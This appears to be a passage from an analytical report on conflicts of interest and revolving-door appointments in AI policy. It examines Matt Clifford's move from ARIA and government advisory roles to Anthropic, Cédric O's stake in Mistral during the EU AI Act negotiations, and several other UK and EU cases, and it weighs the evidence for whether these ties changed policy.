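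The process has become somewhat stricter. Under the UK government's *Updated desk note* (2024), officials considered possible conflicts before an appointment, but the formal declaration came after the minister had confirmed it. The 2026 guidance requires the declaration before confirmation and adds an interview about conflicts for higher-risk appointments. Departments must also list their appointees on a central website, with exemptions for sensitive roles. The Institute for Government had noted that the government promised annual lists in July 2023 and then produced none. The new guidance's model appointment letter still has no clause on later jobs, though its duty of confidentiality continues after the post ends.

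### Matt Clifford's public roles and private interests

Matt Clifford held several of these posts, and his career tested the lighter rules more than anyone else's. He worked at the consultancy McKinsey before co-founding Entrepreneur First at 25, according to ITPro's *Who is Matt Clifford?* The firm brings together talented people who want to start technology companies and invests in those companies.

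In July 2022 he became the first chair of ARIA. From August 2023 he was one of the prime minister's two representatives for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. When he gave evidence about the summit to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that November, he was still running Entrepreneur First and chairing ARIA, and he had also joined AISI's advisory board.

The Labour government kept him on and, in July 2024, asked him to lead the AI Opportunities Action Plan. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Opportunities Action Plan terms of reference* included data, infrastructure, public procurement and regulatory reform. The plan came out in January 2025 with 50 recommendations, and Keir Starmer, then prime minister, accepted all of them. Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns* traces the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, set up in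 2026, to the plan.

Starmer also made Matt Clifford his AI Opportunities Adviser, an unpaid post reporting directly to the prime minister and the science secretary. The UK government's *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser* (2025) lists among his duties advising on Britain's sovereign AI capability and acting as an ambassador to leading AI companies. Nugent's *Matt Clifford steps down as UK prime minister's advisor on AI* (2025) reported that he left at the end of July 2025 to spend more time with a sick relative. He continued to chair ARIA and Entrepreneur First.

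The public learned about his investments five weeks after his work as the Action Plan's lead reviewer had ended, according to DSIT's dates. DSIT published his declaration on 10 October 2024, in answer to a freedom of information request, and withheld the value of his shares. DSIT's *Response* (2024) also shows that the department had not counted the conflicts it had identified for the plan.

DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* lists about 40 direct investments, among them the defence company Helsing and the San Francisco Compute Company. He had also put money into a fund run by Plural, Hogarth's firm. As adviser he agreed to:

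- make no new investments in AI, digital skills or computing infrastructure, and leave his existing holdings as they were unless the permanent secretary agreed to a change;
- take no part in any public procurement decision, or in discussions of matters in which he had a financial interest;
- sell his shares in Faculty, for no more than they were worth when he signed;
- stay out of Entrepreneur First's investment decisions during the appointment and for ten weeks afterwards.

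He had sold the Faculty shares by late February 2025. The other terms were fairly demanding for an unpaid job and would have stopped him from buying into a company just before an announcement that would help it, but they let him keep a large portfolio in the sector he was advising on.

The published list was also far from complete. Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* revealed that Clifford sat on the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital, a £40 million fund focused on AI, while writing the Action Plan. The fund told the newsletter that he had stepped down in the week the newsletter began asking questions. The register also omitted a stake of about 12% that Entrepreneur First held for Clifford and other investors in Accurx, a health technology company. Accurx had earned at least £27 million from the National Health Service in four years.

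Clifford replied that the Hakluyt role was unpaid, that he had attended no meetings, and that he had never worked on health policy affecting Accurx. The newsletter understood that he had told DSIT about these interests and that the department had left them out. On that account, Clifford followed the rules. Ian Blackford, a member of the Committee on Standards in Public Life, called the omission a "failure of government".

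A fuller list, also obtained through a freedom of information request, came out in March 2025. It showed interests in nearly 500 technology companies, 449 of them through Entrepreneur First, according to Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*. Holdings spread that widely give an adviser little reason to favour any one company, but they do give him a reason to favour start-ups and AI developers over other groups. Entrepreneur First's chief operating officer sat on the board of the Startup Coalition, an industry group that lobbied for an exemption from copyright law for AI developers. Recusal from individual contracts would not address his interest in the sector as a whole.

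### Clifford's move to Anthropic

The business appointment rules almost certainly did not cover Clifford's adviser post. The UK government's *Business appointment rules for Crown servants* (2025) apply to civil servants and special advisers, and for senior people the two-year period runs from their last day of paid civil service employment. Clifford was an unpaid office holder, and Feryal Clark, then a DSIT minister, told Parliament that the prime minister's adviser was a direct appointment (Clark, 2025, *Matt Clifford*).

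If Clifford had been a senior special adviser, he would have needed clearance for any new job until the end of July 2027. Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's former chief of staff, went through that process before he joined Anthropic. Clifford joined the same company thirteen months after leaving Downing Street and did not need clearance. His terms required him to discuss with the permanent secretary any sensitive information he still held when he left, but only in relation to its effect on his future investments. The terms were written for an investor, and nobody seems to have planned for him to take a job at an AI laboratory.

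ARIA was a separate matter because Clifford was still its chair. The UK government's *Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies June 2019* (2019) requires board members to give notice before taking another job, and he did so. McDonald (2026), the science minister, described what followed in a letter to Parliament. Officials learned of the Anthropic job on 31 July 2026 and assessed whether he could stay at ARIA. In August the interim permanent secretary agreed that he could, provided he kept out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not let the company profit from what he learned as chair.

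On 2 September, the public learned that Clifford would become Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, leading its work with governments outside North America. In a statement quoted in The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*, he argued that no single actor should make the decisions that shape AI's impact, and that Anthropic took seriously people's wish for a say in that impact. According to Figueiredo (2026), in *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*, the company defended the overlap with his role at ARIA by pointing out that the agency's executives, rather than its chair, decide on procurement and on spending within programmes.

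In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest" because much of the research that ARIA funds involves AI. She asked what assessment the government had made, how it would protect ARIA's independence and the commercial information it holds, and whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to solve.

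An openDemocracy opinion article, *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* (2026), pointed out that ARIA's chair can see confidential details of young British companies and that Anthropic has been buying start-ups. Recusal from "Anthropic-related" business would not help if Anthropic's interest in a start-up only emerged later. Clifford's access to this information seems a stronger objection than the worry that he would steer grants to his employer, because he did not choose the grants.

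Clifford decided to resign on 6 September and announced it the next day. He wrote that he did not want the new job to become "a distraction from Aria's incredible work" (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) says the Guardian reported that MPs had forced him out, while Clifford insisted that nobody had asked him to resign. Both could be true, since heavy public criticism can end an appointment without anyone in government asking for a resignation.

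Jonathan Reynolds, the business and science secretary, asked him to remain until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. McDonald's letter lists the safeguards for those two months:

- Clifford would recuse himself from discussions and decisions on the wider AI sector that could disproportionately benefit Anthropic, directly or indirectly.
- He would not use information from ARIA to help Anthropic, and ARIA would limit the sensitive information it shared.
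- ARIA would agree no partnerships with Anthropic, and he would stay out of any papers or discussions about possible ones.
- He would not use the chair to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile.
- He would report any public position taken by Anthropic that might conflict with his duties as chair.

ARIA also had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using these measures, and its chief executive had to brief the whole board.

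The ban on partnerships is the firmest of these terms because it doesn't depend on Clifford's judgement. Most of the others rely on him, at least at first, to recognise when a paper on, say, computing hardware could help his employer. The September terms are also broader than the August ones, as McDonald describes them, which suggests that the original arrangement was too narrow for a post Clifford had meant to keep indefinitely.

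McDonald did not answer Onwurah's question about conflicts too serious for recusal. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), a second committee chair, Liam Byrne, had asked the government to publish its assessments and the advice behind them. McDonald's letter to Onwurah summarised the August assessment without attaching it. He did ask officials to look at ways to strengthen the department's handling of conflicts.

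ARIA's own *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026) would not have helped an outsider much, because it leaves out personal shareholdings, which members disclose only internally. In January 2026 it also still listed Clifford as the prime minister's adviser, more than five months after he left.

### Poppy Gustafsson

Poppy Gustafsson joined the government after running an AI company, and as a minister she was subject to the stricter rules. She co-founded Darktrace, a British firm that uses AI to detect cyberattacks, and stepped down as its chief executive in September 2024. The American private equity firm Thoma Bravo completed its takeover of Darktrace on 1 October. Nine days later, Starmer made Gustafsson investment minister, with a seat in the House of Lords.

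The takeover paid Darktrace's shareholders in cash, which should have dealt with the most obvious conflict before she took office. It did not end her connection with former colleagues or with the new owner, Thoma Bravo, and an investment minister's job is to attract investment from firms like it. Ministers' past roles are not always made public. In the UK government's *List of Ministers' Interests* (2025), published while she was in office, the Independent Adviser explains that he considers how relevant a role is to the minister's portfolio and how long ago it ended.

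The satirical magazine Private Eye mentioned her Darktrace career in January 2025 in raising wider concerns about conflicts of interest in AI policy. Democracy for Sale repeated the point but cited no decision of hers that had favoured the company. This criticism is much weaker than the criticism of Clifford, whose investments continued while he gave advice.

Gustafsson left the government in September 2025, after less than a year. The UK government's *Business Appointment Rules for ministers* require her to seek the Independent Adviser's advice on any new job until September 2027. Clifford advised the prime minister for about six months and had no such duty.

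### Jim Hagemann Snabe

The European Commission also relies on unpaid advisers from industry. On 3 June 2026 it named Jim Hagemann Snabe its special envoy for industrial AI, to advise its president, Ursula von der Leyen, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology. Snabe used to run the software company SAP. He chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, the German engineering group, and kept that post when he became envoy.

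Four weeks earlier, EU governments and the European Parliament had agreed to loosen the AI Act. The deal delayed the obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2027. It also moved AI in factories and machinery from the Act to separate rules for machines, unless a failure could directly endanger health or safety. Siemens was among the companies that had lobbied hardest for the changes, according to The Next Web's *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash*.

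The Commission said it had thoroughly assessed Snabe's conflicts of interest. He agreed to suspend his roles at Google Cloud and the American AI company C3.ai until his mandate ends on 31 March 2027. Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put "robust safeguards" in place* (2026) reports that further measures would limit the risks if he later returned to industry. A Commission spokesperson gave no details when journalists asked about his links with technology companies.

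*Von der Leyen's AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* (Haeck, 2026) quotes Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, who said of Siemens, "They fought hard against AI rules for themselves". She complained that the same people "now get to decide" how Europe would integrate AI. Her complaint overstates the appointee's formal power, since his task is to advise and to write a report with recommendations. His appointment also came after the deal on the AI Act, so he can't have used the post to obtain that deal.

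But he is advising on how European industry should adopt AI while chairing a company that sells it to factories. Someone who knows that business may well give better advice than an official would, and a chair of Siemens was unlikely to resign for ten months of unpaid work. The Commission could still publish its assessment, as DSIT eventually did with Hogarth's terms, so outsiders could see which subjects, if any, he has to stay out of.

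## Telling whether a tie changed policy

Dates alone rarely settle whether a tie changed policy, as they did for Jim Snabe and the AI Act deal. Usually a former minister joins a company, the government later does something the company wanted, and critics and defenders read opposite things into the same dates. Testing a claim of influence means establishing:

- what the official position was before the tie existed;
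- what the company asked for;
- what contact took place, and between whom;
- what the government decided, and how closely that matches the request;
- what else could explain the decision.

Contact between a company and a government shows only that the company had access. If the government's position then moves towards the company's request, influence is plausible, but the government might have moved anyway, because companies tend to hire people who already agree with them and to lobby governments that are already sympathetic. It helps to compare the government with another that faced the same choice without the tie. Firm proof usually requires a document, such as a draft containing the company's wording or a note in which officials explain why they changed their minds.

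### Cédric O's stake in Mistral

Cédric O advised President Emmanuel Macron and the prime minister on the digital economy from 2017, and was digital minister from March 2019 to May 2022. He became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023 and advised it on public affairs until February 2024, according to the record of a hearing where he testified under oath (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026). Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, testified a day earlier and named only Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix as his co-founders (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). The Prairie Institute, a French AI research centre, describes O as a "non-executive co-founder" in a biography it published.

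| Date | O and Mistral | The AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | O leaves office | France, chairing the Council, circulates duties for general-purpose AI |
| December 2022 | | Governments agree a common position that includes such duties |
| April 2023 | Mistral founded | |
| June 2023 | O helps launch a companies' open letter against the draft Act | Parliament votes for duties on developers of general-purpose models |
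| September 2023 | O and Mensch join the government's AI Commission | |
| November 2023 | | France, Germany and Italy oppose binding rules for the models |
| December 2023 | Investors value Mistral at about $2 billion | Governments and Parliament reach a deal |
| February 2024 | O's public-affairs role ends | Governments approve the final text |

O held his shares through his consultancy, Nopeunteo. According to French press reports, he paid about €176 for them, and the stake was worth €23 million at the end of 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) wrote that the shares had reportedly "earned him" that sum, but this was a paper value that he could realise only by selling.

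Mistral was worth €11.7 billion by September 2025 (Caisse des Dépôts, *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI*, 2025) and $24 billion after a later round (Euronext, *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*). The value of O's stake will have grown more slowly than the company's, since each round creates new shares, and he may have sold some of his. Even at its 2023 value, the stake gave him a very large personal interest in how Europe regulated Mistral's products.

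### What his clearance covered

HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022) cleared O's consultancy ten months before Mistral was founded. Until 20 May 2025 he could not work for the ministries in charge of the economy, finance, local government and digital affairs, or approach them on behalf of clients. Like Stanislas Guerini, he was also barred for three years from approaching former ministerial colleagues and advisers.

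The conditions barred O from the French ministries that worked on the AI Act, but they don't mention the EU institutions. He could therefore lobby the European Commission and the Parliament for Mistral, even on that law, which his old department was negotiating. The conditions also don't mention the president, who is not legally a member of the government but could overrule those ministries.

The HATVP's opinion banned O from owning stakes only in companies whose affairs he had handled as a minister. That is narrower than the ban on owning shares in tech companies that Corporate Europe Observatory describes, and it could not cover a company founded after he left office. The same law was much more effective with an older company, the IT group Atos. *Portes tournantes*, a report by the French corporate watchdog Observatoire des multinationales, says the HATVP refused to let O join Atos because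 his administration had supported it.

The HATVP suggested that O consult it before taking any digital client or stake during his first three years out of office but, as with Clara Chappaz, he could ignore this advice. The opinion also required him to apply again for any new professional activity, but Mistral might count either as a new activity or as just another client of a consultancy the authority had already cleared.

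In June 2024 the HATVP confirmed that it had opened a file on O, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O*. No outcome seems to have been published. The HATVP later cleared him to join the board of the digital marketing company Solocal (*Délibération n° 2024-187 du 9 juillet 2024*, 2024) and to run an education company in which he would hold 49.5% (*Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024*, 2024). Neither opinion mentions Mistral. Each covers only the job described in the application, so they don't clear him over Mistral.

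The silence is hard to interpret because the HATVP doesn't announce when it sends a case to prosecutors. Its president, Jean Maïa, explains this in *Réponse de M. Jean MAÏA au questionnaire*, his written answers to deputies in February 2026. He adds that neither a former official's old employer nor the new one has to answer the HATVP's questions. Searches of public sources would also miss private contact, such as a phone call to a former colleague.

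### The fight over general-purpose models

The European Commission's 2021 proposal regulated particular uses of AI and set no specific duties for general-purpose models. Governments began adding some in 2022. That May, France, which was chairing the Council, proposed applying several of the requirements for high-risk AI to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses. The governments' common position in December kept a version of the idea. Because the chair brokers compromises, the French text does not show what France itself wanted, only that it could accept some binding duties before Mistral existed.

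Mistral wanted the law to cover uses of AI but not the models themselves. O still holds that view. At the May 2026 hearing, he borrowed the engineer Luc Julia's comparison to hammers, which no law regulates, though the law forbids hitting people with them. Cyrielle Chatelain, the deputy questioning him, answered that a hammer doesn't decide where to strike.

Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Mistral, which had 22 employees, met Roberto Viola, the head of the European Commission's digital department, within little more than two months of its founding. Macron hosted Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, for dinner at the Élysée. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and Macron had made an announcement based on it the next. This is unusually direct evidence that such dinners could affect what Macron said, but Dust has no known tie to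 O, and Polu's remark doesn't mention the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory says that Macron listened to O and that O had an "outsized role" in the French position, but it cites no meeting at which O asked for a change.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper proposing mandatory self-regulation of foundation models through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, instead of binding rules. France's position had shifted since December 2022 in the direction Mistral wanted. The three countries hold nearly half of the EU's population and needed only one more government to block the AI Act.

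They did not get what they asked for. Under the final text, developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of openly released models are exempt from part of the documentation duty. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 calculations must also notify the European Commission, test for systemic risks and report serious incidents. O wrongly told deputies that these developers need an authorisation. Corporate Europe Observatory says that most of the obligations Parliament had wanted, including checks on fundamental rights, disappeared, and that only OpenAI's GPT-4 met the 10^25 threshold at the time.

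Mistral therefore failed to keep the law from regulating models, but it won lighter treatment for open models and a threshold above anything it had released. Mensch told *Le Monde* that the result was "perfectly manageable for us". It was much better for Mistral than Parliament's text, though it fell partly short of the November paper.

### Did O make the difference?

French senators accused O of a conflict of interest, and Corporate Europe Observatory argued that Mistral and its German counterpart Aleph Alpha had swayed the outcome of the negotiations. Jean-Noël Barrot, the digital minister at the time, denied any improper influence. O told deputies in 2026 that his views had not changed "d'un iota" (by one iota).

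The best evidence O's critics have that his views changed is a remark he made as minister at a 2022 conference in New York: "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation." He was willing to accept a European framework for AI that differed from the American one. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the draft Act then mostly regulated uses of AI, and O still calls that original version very balanced. He also told deputies that he regretted the delay to the high-risk rules, including those that will apply to his own education company. He could have held all of these views without changing his position.

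His account of the timing is less convincing. He said that the provisions he objected to appeared in September 2023, when he was already at Mistral. But the governments' text had included some duties on general-purpose models since 2022, and Parliament had voted for such duties in June 2023. He is roughly right about one provision, the extra tier for models above a certain computing power, which emerged that autumn. But the open letter he helped to launch in June, signed by 150 companies, already warned that the draft would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty, so he was campaigning publicly against the Act before the date he gives.

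Germany offers the most useful comparison, because Aleph Alpha had no recent digital minister among its founders. The company had twelve meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended a cabinet retreat. In lobbying papers that the campaign group LobbyControl obtained, Aleph Alpha argued for regulating applications rather than models, and the German government took up the point. Being a promising national company with good access was apparently enough to influence the German government, and it may well have been enough in France.

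France also had its own reasons to protect Mistral. Macron's governments had spent years trying to create large French technology companies. O told deputies that annual investment in French start-ups rose from €2 billion in 2016 to about €15 billion in 2022, and that the country had 35 start-ups worth over a billion, up from two or three in 2017. He was describing his own record, but the policy was real and began before Mistral existed. The state also had money in the company. Electron Libre's *The BPI’s Opaque Dual Investment in Mistral AI* reports that Bpifrance, the public investment bank, joined Mistral's first two funding rounds and kept the amounts confidential. Mistral's customers now include the state's digital directorate, the public employment service and the armed forces ministry.

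The champion argument became somewhat less convincing in February 2024, when Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral. Green members of the European Parliament asked whether the start-up had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The sum was tiny for both companies, and a deal announced two months after the negotiations doesn't show that the companies were preparing it while the negotiations were under way.

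On this evidence, Mistral had privileged access, and its existence probably helped change the French position. O's own contribution is unproven. He very likely made it easier for an unknown company to be heard, but the government wanted a French rival to OpenAI and had invested in one, so it would have listened to Mensch anyway.

### The French AI Commission

Élisabeth Borne, then prime minister, set up the Artificial Intelligence Commission in September 2023, while the AI Act was still under negotiation. The economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive, chaired it. O and Mensch were members, alongside academics and people from Google, Meta, Renault and Dassault Systèmes.

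O's conditions barred him from approaching Borne, who had been a minister alongside him, but did not stop her from offering him a seat. Rishi Sunak's conditions had the same gap. The HATVP did not close it when it next considered O's affairs. Its *Délibération n° 2023-244 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023) cleared him to join the board of the consultancy Artefact less than two weeks before the three-country paper became public, and again restricted only his contacts with the French government.

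In March 2024 the Commission published 25 recommendations, including public spending of about €5 billion a year for five years, a €10 billion investment fund, more computing power and easier access to data. Mistral stood to gain from nearly all of these measures. The report came out three months after the deal on the AI Act, so it can't have shaped France's position in the negotiations. The Commission also can't have influenced Bpifrance's first investment in Mistral, which was made before the Commission existed. Any influence on the Act would have had to come through informal conversations that autumn.

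Corporate Europe Observatory objects to how heavily industry was represented on the committee, and to O's membership in particular. The state's need for expertise is a good reason to appoint Mensch, whose interest was obvious to everyone on the committee, but a weaker reason to appoint O, who had never trained a model and whose knowledge of government the state already had.

### Three British cases

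**The Tony Blair Institute and Oracle.** The former British prime minister's institute advises governments on technology. In September 2025, Lighthouse Reports and the *New Statesman* reported that the foundation of Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, had given or pledged the institute at least £257 million since 2021. At a conference in February 2025, Ellison told Blair that governments should bring their scattered data together for AI to use, and mentioned British health records. The institute published a plan for a national data library the same month.

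No one disputes Blair's access to Labour ministers. The effect of Ellison's money is much harder to show, because Labour had promised a national data library in its 2024 manifesto. The institute also promotes digital identity, which Keir Starmer announced in September 2025, but Blair's views on that go back even further, since his government legislated for identity cards in 2006. The donations certainly paid for more staff to argue for these policies. Showing that they changed a decision would require a case where the institute moved towards Oracle's position and ministers then followed.

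Faculty is the AI company whose shares Ian Hogarth and Matt Clifford had to sell. It had worked for Vote Leave, the Brexit campaign that Dominic Cummings directed. Ben Warner, a former Faculty employee and the brother of its chief executive, joined Cummings in Downing Street after the December 2019 election. The *Guardian* reported in May 2020 that Faculty had won at least seven government contracts in 18 months, worth almost £1 million. A single contract for the health service's Covid-19 data work, published that June, was worth more than £1 million.

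The personal link is proven, but Faculty was already a government supplier. In 2018, when Cummings was outside government, the Home Office put £600,000 into a tool the company built to detect Islamic State videos. The pandemic also gave officials a reason to buy quickly from a company they knew. Only the records of how they chose Faculty, and which other companies they considered, could show whether Warner's presence helped.

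The American data company Palantir was a client of Global Counsel, the lobbying firm that Peter Mandelson co-founded. Mandelson kept shares in the firm after he became ambassador to Washington in February 2025. Later that month he accompanied Prime Minister Keir Starmer on a visit to Palantir's Washington office. In September the government announced a partnership under which Palantir would invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain, and in December the Ministry of Defence gave Palantir a contract worth about £240 million without a competition.

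The visit gave Palantir, a client of Mandelson's firm, time with the prime minister that few suppliers get. But Palantir had already been selling to the British state for years. Under Conservative governments, the ministry signed a £75 million agreement with it in 2022, and the health service chose it for a £330 million data platform in 2023. An existing supplier often wins the next contract because switching is expensive, which is a separate problem from the revolving door.

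In February 2026 the Commons voted to make the government release papers on Mandelson's appointment. The first batch, published in March, mostly covered his vetting, his friendship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and his severance pay. Such papers can show who knew about his interests. Evidence about the contract itself would come from the ministry's reasons for not inviting other bids, and any sign that those reasons changed after the visit.
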